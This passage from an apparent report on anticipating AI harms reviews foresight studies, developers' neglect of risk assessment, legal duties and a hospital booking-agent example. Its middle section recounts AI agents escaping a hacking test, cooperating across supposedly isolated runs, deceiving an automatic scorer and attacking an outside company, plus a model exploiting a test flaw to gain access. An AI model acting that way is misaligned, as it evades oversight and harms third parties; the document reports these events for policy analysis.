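For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in the European Union to write short stories about the harm that generative AI could do to the news within five years. After discarding stories that were off-topic or probably machine-written, they analysed the remaining 119. News consumers wrote 35 of these, content creators such as journalists and copywriters wrote 41, and information technology workers wrote 43.

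All the groups wrote about lost jobs, fake news and a more divided society. News consumers wrote much more than the others about personal well-being, and only they described damage to mental health. Content creators focused on the quality of journalism. Only technology workers wrote about people losing control of AI.

These differences support the idea that each group notices what is close to it, but people do not necessarily think of the harms they stand to suffer. Surprisingly, none of the 41 content creators raised copyright, although AI companies could use their work without permission. Copyright appeared only in news consumers' stories, one of which described an illustrator who recognises his own drawing in someone else's work.

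The instructions probably explain some of the differences between the groups. Kieslich and colleagues told each participant to choose a main character from their own group, so a consumer's story was likely to focus on a consumer's feelings. The groups were also so small that a single story could create a difference, and most participants were white and well educated. The study shows what people can imagine, but nobody has checked which of the imagined harms came true.

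In a later study, *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, the same researchers (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) compared lay people with professionals. They collected 100 stories about AI in legal disputes from citizens and legal professionals in the EU and the United States, 25 from each group. An American legal professional imagined an AI that translates and summarises a client's account of what happened to her in her home country, and makes it sound less serious than it was. A European citizen imagined a legal tool that gave better strategies to richer clients because it had learned from the internal documents of large Portuguese law firms. The citizen traced the problem to the training data as precisely as an engineer might. However, people who are paid for stories may use AI to write them. Nineteen participants withdrew their stories after the researchers asked whether AI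 had written them.

Participants' attitudes toward AI matter as well as their occupations. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote about personal chatbots, and the effects they anticipated varied with their social background and their views on AI. A company that recruits only its most enthusiastic users for such an exercise will probably get a different list of effects than if it also included people who distrust the product.

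People can also disagree about what counts as a harm. When Wang and colleagues tested their tool for anticipating harms, it listed feeling left behind as a possible harm to pupils who do not use a maths tutoring app. Some participants thought such effects were crucial, while others argued that a developer should not have to consider people who don't use the product. A developer who decides this alone can exclude harms to non-users before anyone has estimated how likely or serious they are.

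*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) distinguishes experts in a subject, such as privacy, from people whose expertise comes from experience. It leaves open how to resolve disagreements between them. In a "what if" analysis, the team can often record both concerns and postpone choosing between them. When there is only enough money to fix one, someone has to choose, and whoever does should have to give reasons to the people whose concern was not addressed.

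A language model is a poor substitute for either kind of expert. AI assistance improved the quality of teams' work on the chatbot companion but made little difference for the kidney system, so Govers and colleagues suspect that current models help less when a task needs deep expertise.

### Why developers often don't look

Experts broadly agree that developers should look for harms in advance. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98 per cent agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment. Ninety-four per cent thought they should also do so before training.

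Researchers who think it is important to anticipate problems may still not do it. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. All 20 said considering these consequences was important, but none did so proactively, even though 18 had already seen their own work have unintended effects. Four said they spent no time considering them at all.

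Some researchers relied on university ethics boards, which protect the participants in a study but, under American rules, are not allowed to consider its wider effects on society. Others assumed that research with good aims was unlikely to do harm, or that few people would ever use a prototype. One team released a demonstration expecting few users, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The researchers also lacked a standard method for anticipating harm and worked in a profession that rewards fast publication.

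A commercial developer might do better, since it has more staff and can lose customers. But *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), which draws on 11 interviews, reports similar obstacles, including competitive time pressure, company culture and a shortage of tools. Both studies are small and predate the current generation of AI agents, but they still weaken the case for relying on the developer's knowledge, because engineers who could foresee a harm may never consider it unless someone schedules time for it.

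### Who had warned before July 2026?

Warnings are easy to find after something has gone wrong. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who knew how the war had ended thought that outcome had been more likely than people who didn't know thought it was. A fair test of foresight should therefore compare the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, only with what people had written beforehand.

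Koessler and Schuett noted in 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic had let the Alignment Research Center examine GPT-4 and Claude before release. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, wanted to know whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help.

OpenAI itself published a much closer warning. Its September 2024 safety report on the model o1 described a hacking test in which the target had failed to start. The model exploited a mistake in the test's set-up to gain unintended access, and used it to find the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless but saw elements of power-seeking in it, because the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal.

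In 2025, outsiders described what might follow. Mylius's analysis of an untrustworthy agent included a shutdown that came too late. *AI 2027* described a model that could break into other computers and hide there if it escaped, though it was unclear whether it would be inclined to. That part of the scenario is set in January 2027, six months after real agents broke into Hugging Face.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. METR later found something close to this: OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to deceive the automatic scorer. But Bengio and colleagues concluded that tests might miss a dangerous ability, not that a test might harm an outside company. OpenAI and Hugging Face were among the companies that reviewed the report, though the people who ran OpenAI's hacking tests may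 not have read it.

Saeri and colleagues published their study in June, a month before the attack. On average, their experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual. That category included hacking and self-copying but also persuasion and weapons design, so OpenAI could have learned little from the estimate about what to fix. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Because they warned about so many risks, they were likely to have warned about whatever happened, and they deserve little credit for foreseeing this attack.

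None of these documents predicted that hundreds of agents in supposedly separate runs would find a way to cooperate. OpenAI's own staff had the most specific evidence of that, because they had seen agents exchanging messages in May.

People with authority at OpenAI did act on the general worry by building the test environment to isolate the agents. They responded much less effectively to the specific signs that appeared from May onwards, although some of these are clear only in retrospect.

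It would be unfair to expect anyone to have predicted the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI says the agents used, but a company can plan for isolation to fail without knowing how it will fail. OpenAI had good reason to do so from September 2024, when its own report described a model going beyond the limits of a test.

This history suggests that makers are the better source of specific warnings, and that outsiders are more willing to state a danger publicly and keep repeating it. It gives little reason to think that the people harmed should do the anticipating. Hugging Face could not prepare for a test it did not know about, although it could defend itself against attackers in general.

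### Who has a legal duty to foresee harm?

The European Union's AI Act puts most of the duty to anticipate problems on the maker. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers of those systems will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They will have to consider the intended use and any misuse that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Public bodies and some companies that deploy certain high-risk systems will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them.

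These duties depend on how the Act classifies a system. In their study of legal disputes, Kieslich and colleagues point out that an AI system for helping judges research and apply the law can be high-risk, while lawyers' and citizens' own use of AI generally is not. Yet a citizen who abandons a good case because of a chatbot's bad advice may be just as badly off. They add that neither the Act nor the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology requires companies to involve citizens or vulnerable groups in assessing risks.

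Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, turns this into something close to a "what if" analysis. Signatories agree to write scenarios for each such risk they identify, and they must always consider loss of control over a model. They have some freedom over how many scenarios they write and in how much detail. These requirements probably did not cover the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because the Act exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

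Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally and from models that get around oversight. But the requirement covers only foreseeable risks that meet the same high threshold as the law's whistleblower protections, and an attack on a single company could easily fall below it. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also relies on a framework that the developer writes. Under these laws, developers must record the risks they foresee but have considerable freedom to decide how thoroughly to look for them.

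A duty to address foreseeable risks could reward a company for not looking for them. Courts in negligence cases usually avoid this by asking what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and public warnings can help them decide. After February 2026, for example, a developer would have found it harder to argue that nobody expected models to exploit loopholes in their tests. Outsiders' warnings can therefore have some legal force even if the developer ignores them.

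### Dividing the work at the hospital

The hospital with the booking agent could have different people think of each failure, check for it and act on it. The table splits these three tasks for each row of the hospital's worksheet and keeps the owners the hospital has already named. People who argue over whether makers, outsiders or affected people should do the anticipating seem to assume that one group must do the whole job.

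| Failure | Who is likely to think of it | Who checks for it | Who acts | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent treats an urgent letter as routine | Clerks and specialists | An external evaluator, using old letters | Booking manager | Next year's letters may be different |
| The agent chooses the wrong clinic | Nurses | Clinic staff, a week ahead | Head nurse | A clinic may change what it treats without telling anyone |
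| The agent underestimates short letters | Clerks and family doctors | An external evaluator, comparing doctors' practices | Medical director | The pattern may take years to appear |
| A model update changes the agent's decisions | The software company | The hospital's IT engineers | IT manager | The hospital cannot see what the company changed |
| A patient misses the text message and loses her slot | Patients, with a clerk and an engineer | A clerk, using the morning comparison | Booking manager | Neither supplier is responsible for how the two programs interact |
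| The agent books the wrong person | Patients and clerks | The hospital's IT engineers | IT manager | The health number in the letter may itself be wrong |

The software company has to supply the facts only it knows, such as when the agent closes a referral. The hospital should write this into the contract, because a supplier has little reason to volunteer details that might worry a customer. The external evaluator should draw up her own list of possible problems before she sees the hospital's, so that the hospital's ideas don't limit hers.

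Patients are harder to involve well. One patient at a workshop cannot represent everyone who has no mobile phone, has recently moved or struggles with the language. The hospital could pay 30 recent patients to describe how a referral might go wrong, as Kieslich and colleagues did with other groups. It could include some who dislike the idea of an AI booking system. It should then tell all 30 which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

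A regulator can find patterns that no single hospital would notice. If 50 hospitals use the same agent and each loses one urgent patient a year, every hospital may treat its own case as a freak accident, but an official who receives all 50 reports is likely to investigate. The hospital's insurer could also make the morning comparison of referrals and appointments a condition of cover.

Dividing the work also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has dealt with an awkward case. In the case of the lost patient, the agent's supplier and the booking system's supplier could each examine its own product thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The hospital should therefore make one person responsible for the whole list, including problems that no single row covers.

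She would still struggle with failures that begin outside the hospital. Suppose family doctors discover that the agent gives earlier dates to letters containing the word "urgent". More of them will start to use it, and the patients of doctors who don't will wait longer. Family doctors could easily predict this, but they don't work for the hospital, and their own patients benefit from the habit. The hospital cannot order them to stop. It can count how often each practice uses the word and have specialists check a sample of the letters, but somebody has to think of doing this before every letter contains the word.
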